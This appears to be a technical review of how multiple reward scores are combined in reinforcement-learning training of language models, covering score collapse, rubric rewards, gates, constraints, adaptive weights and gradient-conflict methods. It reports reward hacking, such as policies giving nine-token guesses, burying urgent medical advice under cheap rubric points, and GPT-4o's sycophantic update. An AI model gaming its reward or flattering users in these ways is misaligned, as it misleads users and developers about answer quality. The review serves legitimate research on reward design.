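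Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a much looser limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of its responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, were over the limit. With equal weights, 2.1% were over it after GRPO and 0.2% after GDPO. Halving the weight on length, as a developer might do to give correctness priority, changed these shares by only 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. The share over the limit did not clearly rise until the weight was cut to 0.25.

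In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the easier score, length, dominated only temporarily. It reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered under both GRPO and GDPO, although it declined again under GRPO after about 400 steps. Once every response meets a fixed limit, the length score no longer varies and adds nothing to the advantage, so correctness again decides the update. Recovery also requires that some responses within the limit are still correct. Many competition problems can be solved in 4,000 tokens, but the policies that had learned to answer in nine tokens had no room for any reasoning.

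GRPO with equal weights and GDPO both moderately lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, from 55.4% to 50.2% and 53.1% respectively. Both slightly raised its accuracy on the easier MATH benchmark.

### Many cheap criteria in place of one easy score

When a rubric's score is a weighted sum, many easy criteria can together outweigh the one that matters most, even if no single criterion dominates, because points gained on some make up for points lost on others. For example, a medical rubric might have 30 equally weighted criteria, each worth about 3.3 points out of 100. One is met by making the right decision about urgent care, and another by reminding the patient to drink fluids. Raising the chance of the right decision from 50% to 60% adds 0.33 points to the expected reward. Including a missing reminder adds the full 3.3 points and takes one sentence.

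*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by making small edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unjustified high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about a point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test can't be distinguished from the judge's noise. An answer that dropped the key advice and named one more relevant item would therefore score higher than the original.

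The trained policy replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that a referral should not be buried in a long text. In another case, the policy wrote more than 2,000 characters before it first advised calling the emergency services. In a rerun that tracked progress, average appropriateness, the score on the physicians' criteria, fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

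Length is an obvious possible explanation, since answers were about four times as long after training as before. The researchers tested this and other explanations by changing one thing at a time. In the main experiment, the untrained model scored 54.1.

| Change to training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 26.0 |
| Answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Different weights on the criteria | 25.3 |
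| Same criteria, grouped so that all in a group must hold | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 |

Shorter answers and new weights had almost no effect. Both changes to how the judge's verdicts were combined recovered a substantial part of the loss without rewording any criterion, which is strong evidence that compensation was one cause. There were other causes too, because both policies still ended well below the untrained model. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop learning.

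Whether summing the criteria scores does harm depends on what the criteria reward. Under the same kind of training, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The medical criteria often give points for merely mentioning a topic. The science criteria require things like a specific derivation, so naming the topic scores nothing, but the policy could still gain points by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

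### Larger models and real feedback

Most of the severe collapses involved artificial scores. No developer wants negative answers for their own sake, and a 200-token limit is harsh for models whose solutions averaged over 300 tokens when trained on correctness alone. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the target for the conciseness score kept changing, and the clarity score was based on signs such as numbered steps or the words "first" and "then". These experiments show that merging can cause a collapse and help explain how, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens with scores that a careful team would choose. The 4,000-token limit is a more realistic test, and the damage there was smaller and partly temporary. The medical rubrics are also realistic, though a language model rather than a physician applied them.

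Model size is a weaker objection, because Li and colleagues repeated two of their tests on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When they rewarded responses under 512 tokens, the model fell to nine-token answers early on, recovered, and then oscillated. It ended at an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 for training on correctness alone. When they rewarded negative answers, the model's accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then collapsed to 0.044, so a shorter run would have suggested that the larger model was unaffected.

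Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, also collapsed when negative answers earned a reward. With a reward for brevity, the result depended on the merging method. Some runs ended up guessing without reasoning, while others kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62 by reasoning in fewer than 128 tokens. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766. These results and the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 suggest that what a model can already do within the easy score's limits matters at least as much as its size.

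A well-known commercial example is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

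This case fits the pattern of an added score that looks reasonable by itself but shifts the balance of the total. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used memory and newer data, and published neither the weights nor a run without the ratings. The update had done well in both the company's standard evaluations and its trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

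## Gates, constraints and adaptive weights

When training on merged scores collapsed, it was usually because some responses earned an easy score without the hard one, and the policy learned to write more of them. A developer can withhold credit from such responses, require a minimum level of some score, or keep adjusting the weights during training. Each method replaces the fixed trade-off of a weighted sum with a different assumption about how the qualities relate.

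### Gates

With a gate, a response gets credit for one quality only if it also does well enough on another. In Liu and colleagues' definition, the easier score counts in full if the harder one reaches a threshold, and counts as zero otherwise. The table applies this rule and two related ones to the four responses scored for correctness and brevity.

| Response | Plain sum | Brevity gated on correctness | Minimum or product |
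|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: right and short | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D: wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gated rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0 match the preferences of the user who cares about brevity only in correct answers. No weighted sum of the two scores can produce these rewards. GRPO turns them into advantages of 0.30, −0.90, 1.51 and −0.90. Training now lowers the probability of the wrong but short answer, which had an advantage of zero under the plain sum.

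Liu and colleagues tested the gate on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. An answer earned the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if it was correct. The table shows the results on the AIME competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
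| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate turned a small loss of accuracy relative to the untrained model into a small gain. It also led to more over-long answers, which follows from the rule because the policy earns nothing for stopping early on a problem it can't solve. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With GRPO, it helped only on AIME and slightly lowered accuracy on three of the others.

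The gate also let a developer use the weight on length to tune the balance again. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.5 had hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit without the gate, but each cut increased the number once the gate was in place.

A gate limits only the scores that depend on it. In code training, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test, then added an ungated reward for programs that ran without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on the CodeContests benchmark, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four coding benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. A program can run without errors and still give wrong output, so the added reward was partly another score that was easy to earn.

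### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues built a gate for any number of scores. One score, the anchor, multiplies all the others:

reward = anchor × (1 + λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Each s is another score between 0 and 1, and each λ sets the size of that score's bonus. If correctness is the anchor, brevity is the only other score and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and a correct and short answer earns 1.

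They proved that this reverses the result for equal sums in their model of three strategies (giving up, guessing briefly and working the problem out). GRPO with sampling noise averaged out eventually leads any starting policy to always work the problem out, for any positive λ. The proof requires only that worked solutions sometimes succeed and that compatibility, the chance of being both correct and short, is below 1. A short wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

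The theorem is less informative about λ than it seems, because the model gives guesses and worked solutions the same compatibility. Suppose a quick method is right 60% of the time and always short, while a careful one is right 90% of the time and always long. With λ = 1, the quick method gets an average reward of 0.6 and the careful one 0.45, so training gives up 30 percentage points of accuracy for brevity. The quick method gets the higher reward whenever its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the careful method's. With λ = 0.1, it would need to be right more than about 82% of the time. The gate removes credit for wrong answers, but λ still determines how many right answers the developer will give up for shorter ones.

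In the experiments with λ = 1, the loss of accuracy was modest. The table shows Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the 200-token limit.

| Training | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Average tokens | Responses both right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Trust-anchored gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

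When the second score rewarded negative answers, the gated policy solved 0.632 of the problems, about the same as with correctness alone. In code with the 60-millisecond limit, it solved 0.595, compared with 0.593, and its programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486. With correctness, brevity and negative answers in one run, it kept 90% of the accuracy that training on correctness alone gave, while the equal sum kept about 5%.

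#### Choosing the anchor

Developers usually know which score matters most. When they don't, Li and colleagues propose training the starting policy briefly on each score alone, measuring how far it moves, and using the score that moved it least as the anchor. They reason that the starting policy very rarely produces tricks such as nine-token answers or programs that exit at once, so a score that such a trick can satisfy will move the policy a long way.

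They measure the movement as KL divergence per token, on text that the newly trained policy writes. Training Qwen3-1.7B for 300 steps on brevity moved it by 3.47, and 300 steps on correctness moved it by 0.29. The result depends on which policy writes the text. Text from the starting policy almost never contains the trick, and on that text Qwen3-4B seemed to have moved less for brevity (0.15) than for correctness (0.68), so the rule would have chosen brevity.

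The procedure picked correctness as the anchor in every setting, so it hasn't yet been used to decide a case where the answer wasn't obvious. If nearly every response already does well on one score, training on that score barely changes the policy, so the procedure makes that score the anchor. The gate is then open almost all the time, and the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the other scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a score matches what the developer wants.

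### Gates with unreliable evaluators

A checker for mathematics answers is rarely wrong, so a gate that depends on it rarely closes by mistake. Rubric judges are less reliable, and one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a plain sum of rubric criteria with hard and soft gates on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with soft gates. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9.

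The soft gate treats each verdict as a probability. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to "uses evidence well" and 0.5 to "the facts are right", and the second is a strong prerequisite for the first. If the facts are wrong, the credit for evidence shrinks to a fifth. The expected credit is then

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54

A hard gate would give either 0.9 or 0, depending on whether the 0.5 passed a threshold. For weak prerequisites, Lv and colleagues keep 0.6 of the credit. They keep none when a criterion applies only in a certain context. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

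These results show that the right strength for a gate depends on how far the developer trusts the evaluator that controls it. Hard rules can still help. In the medical experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, all-or-nothing groups of criteria did better than the plain sum on the physicians' criteria. Soft gates also require a person or model to work out which criteria depend on which. If a dependency is missed, a response can receive credit it didn't earn, as it can under the plain sum.

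### Minimum and product rules

A developer who regards two qualities as equally indispensable may not want to choose an anchor. The developer can instead use the minimum rule, which rewards a response according to its lowest score, or the product rule, which multiplies the scores. When the scores are pass-or-fail, the two rules are identical, and a response earns a reward only if it passes on every score.

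However, the policy may almost never write such a response. Before training, about 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers in Li and colleagues' brevity test were both correct and under 200 tokens. If that rate held for every prompt, a group of eight answers would contain at least one such answer only 2.4% of the time. In the other 97.6% of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing, even from answers that are correct but too long.

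When a reward does arrive, it may reinforce the wrong habit. Nine-token guesses were both right and short about 20% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the worked solutions that training on correctness alone produces. Guessing therefore earned more reward under the minimum rule. The trust-anchored policy reached 33.2%, so it did better on the minimum rule's reward than the policy trained on that rule. Partial credit for right but long answers kept the trust-anchored policy solving problems until it learned to solve them in fewer words.

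The minimum rule also did badly with negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution, so the rule gave no reward on the rest. The smaller Qwen3 model ended at 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone, and the larger one collapsed to 0.051.

Graded scores make rewards less scarce, because almost every response has a lowest score above zero. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models with language-model judges that gave a graded score for each criterion. They tested one rule based on the lowest score and another that let certain hard requirements veto a response. Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained with either rule scored 3.7 to 7.0 points higher than before training, but 2.9 to 4.3 points lower than models trained with an equally weighted sum. A rule that depends on the lowest score gives little reward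 for improving on other criteria, and a single mistakenly low score from the judge can pull down the whole reward.

A product of graded scores also lets a high score on one quality compensate for a low score on another. Helpfulness of 0.9 and safety of 0.5 give the same product, 0.45, as the reverse, and doubling the helpfulness score makes up for halving the safety score. Only a score of exactly zero works as a veto. If scores can be negative, the method fails altogether, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

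Another supposedly strict rule turned out to be equivalent to the plain sum when scores are pass-or-fail. It adds the logarithms of two S-shaped curves, so that a low score on either should hurt more than a high score helps. With the settings Li and colleagues used, failing both tests gives −4.25, passing one gives −2.25 and passing both gives −0.25. These values are equally spaced, like the plain sum's 0, 1 and 2, so GRPO's advantages are the same.

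#### A product of safety checks

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a product rule on agents, which are models that act through software tools. For a harmful request, the product was 1 only if the agent finished, refused and called no tool. The paper's own method takes a weighted average over four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe tool inputs, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Breaking a strict criterion gives the whole dimension a penalty score, but the other dimensions still count.

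On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks was 52.7% before training, 24.2% after training with the product and 15.9% with the weighted average. Tool-calling accuracy was about the same after both, at 80.8% and 79.5%. On Qwen3-14B the difference in risk was much smaller, 26.4% against 24.8%. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the product reduced tool-calling accuracy from 68.4% to zero in all three runs. Training GLM on a single verdict from a separate safety model caused the same failure, so this isn't clear evidence against products.

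The weighted average is also gated on finishing. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing gets −0.5, and one that finishes gets between −1 and 1, minus 0.6 if it gives no reasoning. An agent that would score below −0.5 by finishing therefore does better by not finishing. The designer of a gate has to check that failing it gives the lowest possible score.

### Constraints

A constraint sets a required level for one score and lets training maximise another. For instance, a developer might want the most correct policy whose answers are short at least half the time. The usual method turns the requirement into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the reward is correctness + ν × brevity, and after every batch

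ν ← max{0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of short answers)}

Suppose ν is 0.5 and 10% of the answers in a batch are short. The shortfall is 0.4, so ν rises by 0.02 to 0.52, and brevity counts slightly more in the next batch. If every answer is short, ν falls by 0.025 per batch and takes 20 batches to go from its starting value of 0.5 to zero. In the mathematics runs, that was too late to stop the collapse.

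This rule gives brevity a positive weight below the required level and no weight above it. The requirement covers only the average, so a policy that writes half its answers in nine tokens and half in 500 satisfies it. That may be harmless for brevity, but it is a weakness for safety because many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

At any moment the multiplier method is still a weighted sum, so it has the same trouble where the Pareto front bends inward. Suppose again that three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for correctness and brevity, and that average brevity must be at least 0.4. Only the balanced policy meets the requirement and is ever correct. But the first policy has the highest total when ν is below 1, and the second when ν is above 1. So ν climbs past 1, the policy flips from one extreme to the other, ν falls, and the policy flips back.

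Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the method to preference training in *Safe RLHF* (2024). They collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model on one and a cost model on the other, and used a multiplier to hold the expected cost below a limit. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the level at which each of several learned scores stopped tracking quality, and used constraints to try to keep training from pushing the score past it. Li and colleagues borrowed the multiplier from that work for their test but set only a floor under brevity. Because the weight on brevity couldn't go below zero, it couldn't discourage excessive brevity, so the test provides little evidence about constraints that also set a ceiling.

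*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the constraint to each response instead of to the average. Its method, CGPO, uses a mixture of judges, some of them programs and some language models, to check each response for violations. Training then favours high-reward responses that pass the checks. This stops compliant responses from offsetting violations, but it makes the constraint a kind of gate, which depends on accurate judges.

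#### Ranked objectives

Constraints can also approximate lexical priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that maximises the top-ranked reward, then maximises the next one while keeping the first within a small tolerance of its best level, and so on down the list. The procedure never reduces the ranking to one fixed reward, so the impossibility result for scalar rewards does not apply.

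Much depends on the size of the tolerance. With no tolerance, the second reward only breaks exact ties, which noisy measurements hide. Li and colleagues put the noise in their held-out scores at about two percentage points, so a tolerance narrower than that would mean little there. A wider one permits a fixed loss on the top reward for any gain on the next, however small. Compared with training on correctness alone, their trust-anchored policy had a solve rate 5.3 points lower and answers 44% shorter on average. A developer with a tolerance of two points would have to reject that exchange, while one with a tolerance of six points would accept it even if the answers were only one token shorter.

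The procedure also requires the best attainable level of the top reward. In language-model training, accuracy often keeps rising until the run ends, so this level is a guess.

### Weights that follow progress

Gates, constraints and rankings all require someone to decide which score takes priority. Adaptive weighting avoids this by shifting weight towards the scores that are lagging.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the simplest signal. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each score within its group, as GDPO does, and multiplies its stated weight by

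(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average score in the batch as a fraction of the possible range, and γ sets how strongly the weights adapt. With γ = 0.75, a format score at 95% of its maximum gets a factor of 0.11 and a correctness score at 30% gets 0.77, so correctness gains a sevenfold advantage over its stated weight.

This also corrects a side effect of GDPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so magnifies rare failures. For a pass-or-fail score whose pass rate p is the same in every group, γ = 0.5 makes the effective weight on the raw score

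√(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 1/√p

The weight no longer grows without limit as p approaches 1, but rare successes still count for more.

SA-MRPO achieved higher mathematics accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, including 16.5% against 11.5% on AIME for Qwen2.5-7B. In ten of the 15, more of its answers exceeded the length limit, though never more than 1.7% of them. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with several methods, using two or three random seeds for each. SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% over four benchmarks, against 42.6% for GDPO and 47.4% for the best rival, which it beat by about one standard deviation. The untrained model averaged 47.8%, with answers more than twice as long. Compared with the untrained model, SA-MRPO raised accuracy on MATH from 60.0% to 77.0% but lowered it on AIME, which has the hardest problems, from 50.0% to 28.3%.

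*Focal Reward* uses a similar factor for rubric criteria. It estimates how well a group's best responses already meet each criterion and multiplies the stated weight by roughly the square of the remaining shortfall. The factor is 0.01 for a criterion at 90% and 0.36 for one at 40%. The better of its two versions beat the best fixed weights in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. On general tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses that met the initially hard criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the share for easy ones fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Answers were also about 20% shorter. When Huang and colleagues computed the weights once and then froze them, the average was no better than with ordinary fixed weights, so the benefit came from continual adjustment.

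AMRP, the method of Yuan and colleagues, gives a score more weight if its average is below that of the others, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. It multiplies these three factors and rescales the weights to average 1. Suppose three pass-or-fail scores have steady averages of 0.2 for accuracy, 0.9 for format and 0.9 for length. With the default settings, the weights become about 2.73, 0.14 and 0.14. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then receives 0.27, and a correct answer that fails the other two tests receives 2.73. With equal weights, they would receive 2 and 1.

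On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% with equal fixed weights and 55.9% before training. The format score fell from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3. Yuan and colleagues attribute these drops to hard problems, whose long solutions often reach the token limit before the answer is complete. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy by about four points.

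None of these methods guarantees that a satisfied score stays satisfied, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for their own. The methods also can't distinguish a low score that the policy could still improve from one that no policy could raise. A broken evaluator that gives every response 0.2 keeps a large weight throughout training, and under AMRP its lack of progress also pushes that weight up. A constant score adds nothing to the advantage, but if the evaluator's scores vary at random, the large weight amplifies the noise.

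### Whose priorities an adaptive weight expresses

A fixed weight represents how much a quality matters. An adaptive weight also depends on how badly the policy is doing on that quality, and this second factor can easily outweigh the first. When Yuan and colleagues set accuracy's priority in AMRP to twice that of format or length, average accuracy was 60.2%, against 60.7% with equal priorities. With fixed weights, the same change had raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%. Huang and colleagues started one version of their method from equal weights and another from weights proposed by GPT-4o, and both ended with nearly the same division of weight between hard and easy criteria. They count this as robustness, which it is if the starting weights were arbitrary, but if those weights reflected someone's considered priorities, the method mostly overrode them.

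One defence of adaptive weights is that they are only a training schedule, a better way to reach the policy that the developer's stated weights would rank first. The AMRP runs in the table can test this claim. They all started from equal priorities, so the plain average of their final scores shows whether the method served those priorities.

| Task and model | Accuracy or correctness, fixed → adaptive | Average of all scores, fixed → adaptive |
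|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 37.5 → 60.7 | 75.4 → 66.8 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 15.9 → 18.6 | 70.5 → 71.0 |
| Answers with citations, Qwen3-4B | 38.4 → 43.7 | 51.0 → 59.1 |
| Answers with citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 → 65.7 | 59.2 → 75.6 |

The defence holds in three rows. In the two citation tasks, fixed weights had left the policy worse on both qualities, and adaptive weights improved both. The defence fails for mathematics on Qwen3-4B, where the adaptive policy is worse by the stated standard, yet hardly anyone would choose the fixed-weight policy, since it solves far fewer problems than the untrained model. More likely, equal weights never described what the developers wanted, and AMRP happened to correct them because the hardest score was also the most important.

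That coincidence is common in mathematics and code, and the experiments rely on it heavily. It may not hold elsewhere. If the hardest criterion in a rubric were an elaborate house style, the same rule would move weight from accuracy to style for as long as style lagged.

Adjusting weights to difficulty is easier to justify when the criteria are all evidence about one underlying quality. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubric's fixed points set how much a criterion should count but don't measure how well it separates the policy's current responses. They use a statistical model of the kind used to score exams, which infers one level of quality from the whole pattern of passes and fails. On the hard criteria in medicine and science, this scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO. An examiner can rely more on the questions that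 separate the candidates without changing what the exam measures. But when the scores stand for different values, such as safety and brevity, the same adjustment changes how much of one the policy will give up for the other.

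## Separate gradients, value estimates and training turns

Gates and adaptive weights still reduce the scores to one number per response before the update is computed. Other methods keep the scores separate for longer by computing a gradient or value estimate for each one, training on one at a time, or applying each to particular tokens. All the scores still change the same model, so each method needs another way to resolve conflicts between them.

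### When gradients conflict

A score's gradient g points in the direction in parameter space that raises the score's average fastest. A small step d changes that average by about g · d, the inner product of the gradient and the step (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative, which means they point more than 90 degrees apart. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other score.

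Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for correctness and g₂ = (−1.6, 1.2) for brevity. Their inner product is −1.6, so they conflict. The brevity gradient is twice as long, so it outweighs the correctness gradient in their sum, (−0.6, 1.2). A step in that direction lowers correctness.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

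g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Here |g₂|² is 4, so g₁′ is g₁ + 0.4g₂, or (0.36, 0.48). The same operation turns g₂ into (0, 1.2), and the two adjusted gradients add up to (0.36, 1.68). PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.68 and 0.32, which give about (0.18, 0.38). A step in that direction raises both scores equally. The table compares the three rules for steps of the same length.

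| Rule | Direction | Change in correctness | Change in brevity | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.45 | +1.79 | +1.34 |
| PCGrad | (0.36, 1.68) | +0.21 | +0.84 | +1.05 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.38) | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.84 |

The plain sum of the gradients is the direction in which the total score rises fastest. If the developer values both scores equally, the loss of correctness is acceptable. Yu and colleagues agree that conflict alone does no harm. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the slopes change quickly along the step (high curvature). A large step then raises the score with the longer gradient by less than that gradient predicts, and lowers the other score by more than its gradient predicts.

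"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that one PCGrad step gives a better total than one plain step under certain conditions on the angle, the lengths, the curvature and the step size. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because the curvature along the step would have to be at least 1.64 times the maximum that the theorem allows anywhere. If the brevity gradient were ten times longer, that factor would fall to 0.42, and the conditions could hold. The theorem therefore covers badly unbalanced gradients and large steps, and most conflicts are milder.

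Both methods still weight the gradients. PCGrad's direction equals 2.6g₁ + 1.4g₂, and MGDA's equals 0.68g₁ + 0.32g₂. Both give correctness about twice the weight of brevity, only because the correctness gradient is shorter. A gradient can be short because small changes to the current policy barely affect the score, or because the evaluator uses a narrow scale. Nobody chose the resulting trade-off, and it changes at every step.

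Both methods also stop if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if their lengths differ. No small step can then improve both scores, so stopping makes sense for a developer who won't accept a drop in either one. But training can stop this way at many different policies, and the path it takes determines which one the developer gets. Yu and colleagues think the gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed in practice because each batch gives a noisy gradient.

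With more than two scores, PCGrad compares the gradients in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the random order is important to PCGrad's success, and describes this as a hint that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

### The defence of plain summation

Yu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning on several tasks. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on such gains.

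*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with a plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1. The experiments used image tasks and Meta-World, a benchmark in which one network controls a simulated robot arm in 10 or 50 tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum once it was combined with standard techniques from single-task training, such as a penalty on large parameters and normalised rewards. Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum looked weak in Yu and colleagues' experiments because those runs did not normalise rewards.

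They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by regularising training, which delays overfitting. One of these methods, GradDrop, randomly discards gradient entries whose signs conflict between tasks. On a face-recognition dataset, a version that ignored the signs when discarding entries did about as well, so GradDrop's benefit does not seem to come from resolving conflict.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They trained 54 models, combining nine weightings of the two languages with six learning rates, to trace the curve of best trade-offs that weighted sums could reach. PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialised methods all produced trade-offs on the same curve. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods hardly changed during training,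 so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. Weighted sums can in theory miss compromises where a Pareto front bends inward, but the specialised methods didn't find any of these here either.

For French and Romanian, with Romanian data scarce, a weighted sum split about 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages. The specialised methods ended near equal weights and did worse on new text.

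Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have reported gains that were not real. Results varied six to seven times as much across just a few learning rates as across random seeds. A new method can therefore look better just because researchers tuned the baseline less carefully. On the face dataset, published error rates for the same plain sum ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%.

Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights work well enough with proper regularisation, whereas Xin and colleagues found that the weights matter and recommend searching for them. A search takes many training runs, so a method that reaches the Pareto front in one run could still save work. But the user doesn't choose which point on the front the method reaches, and in the translation experiments the ranking of the methods changed with the importance given to each language.

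In both studies, each task also had its own output, even when several tasks used the same image. When several evaluators score one written answer, their training signals all apply to the same tokens. Neither study tested that case, and Xin and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Separate value estimates for robots

Robot learning comes closer, because several reward terms usually score the same movement. Some terms reward the task, such as running forward, while others, called regularisers, penalise wasted energy or jerky motion. Ordinary PPO adds the terms and trains a value network to predict their total. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) gives the network a separate output for each term.

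Suppose the robot's expected reward is 5 points for running and −3 for energy, and it then earns 6 and −4. The total is 2 in both cases, so ordinary PPO computes an advantage of zero. Separate forecasts give advantages of +1 for running and −1 for energy.

Their method, GCR-PPO, computes a gradient from each of these advantages and applies PCGrad with a priority rule. If a task reward conflicts with a regulariser, the method changes only the regulariser's gradient. In the two-parameter example, giving correctness priority leaves g₁ at (1, 0) and changes g₂ to (0, 1.2). The combined update, (1, 1.2), raises correctness by as much as g₁ alone would, but it slightly lowers brevity. For conflicts between two task rewards or two regularisers, the method uses ordinary PCGrad. Unlike GDPO, it divides all the advantages by one shared number, which preserves the relative sizes the designer gave the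 rewards.

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with PPO on 13 standard robot tasks, with ten runs of each. GCR-PPO earned more total reward on ten of the tasks, and its average gain across all 13 was 4.6%. Two tasks, both with two-legged robots, account for almost nine-tenths of that gain, and the average on the other 11 was about 0.6%. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting gradients. Since PPO maximises total reward directly, GCR-PPO did better at PPO's own objective on the ten tasks where it won, rather than just choosing a different trade-off.

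The researchers also added up to four style objectives to a running task and up to six to a throwing task, such as keeping the hips at a certain height. The table shows the average change in reward relative to PPO as they added the parts of the method one by one.

| Version | 13 standard tasks | Running and throwing with added objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value estimates only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
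| Plus PCGrad, all rewards equal | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Plus priority for task rewards | +4.6% | +41.2% |

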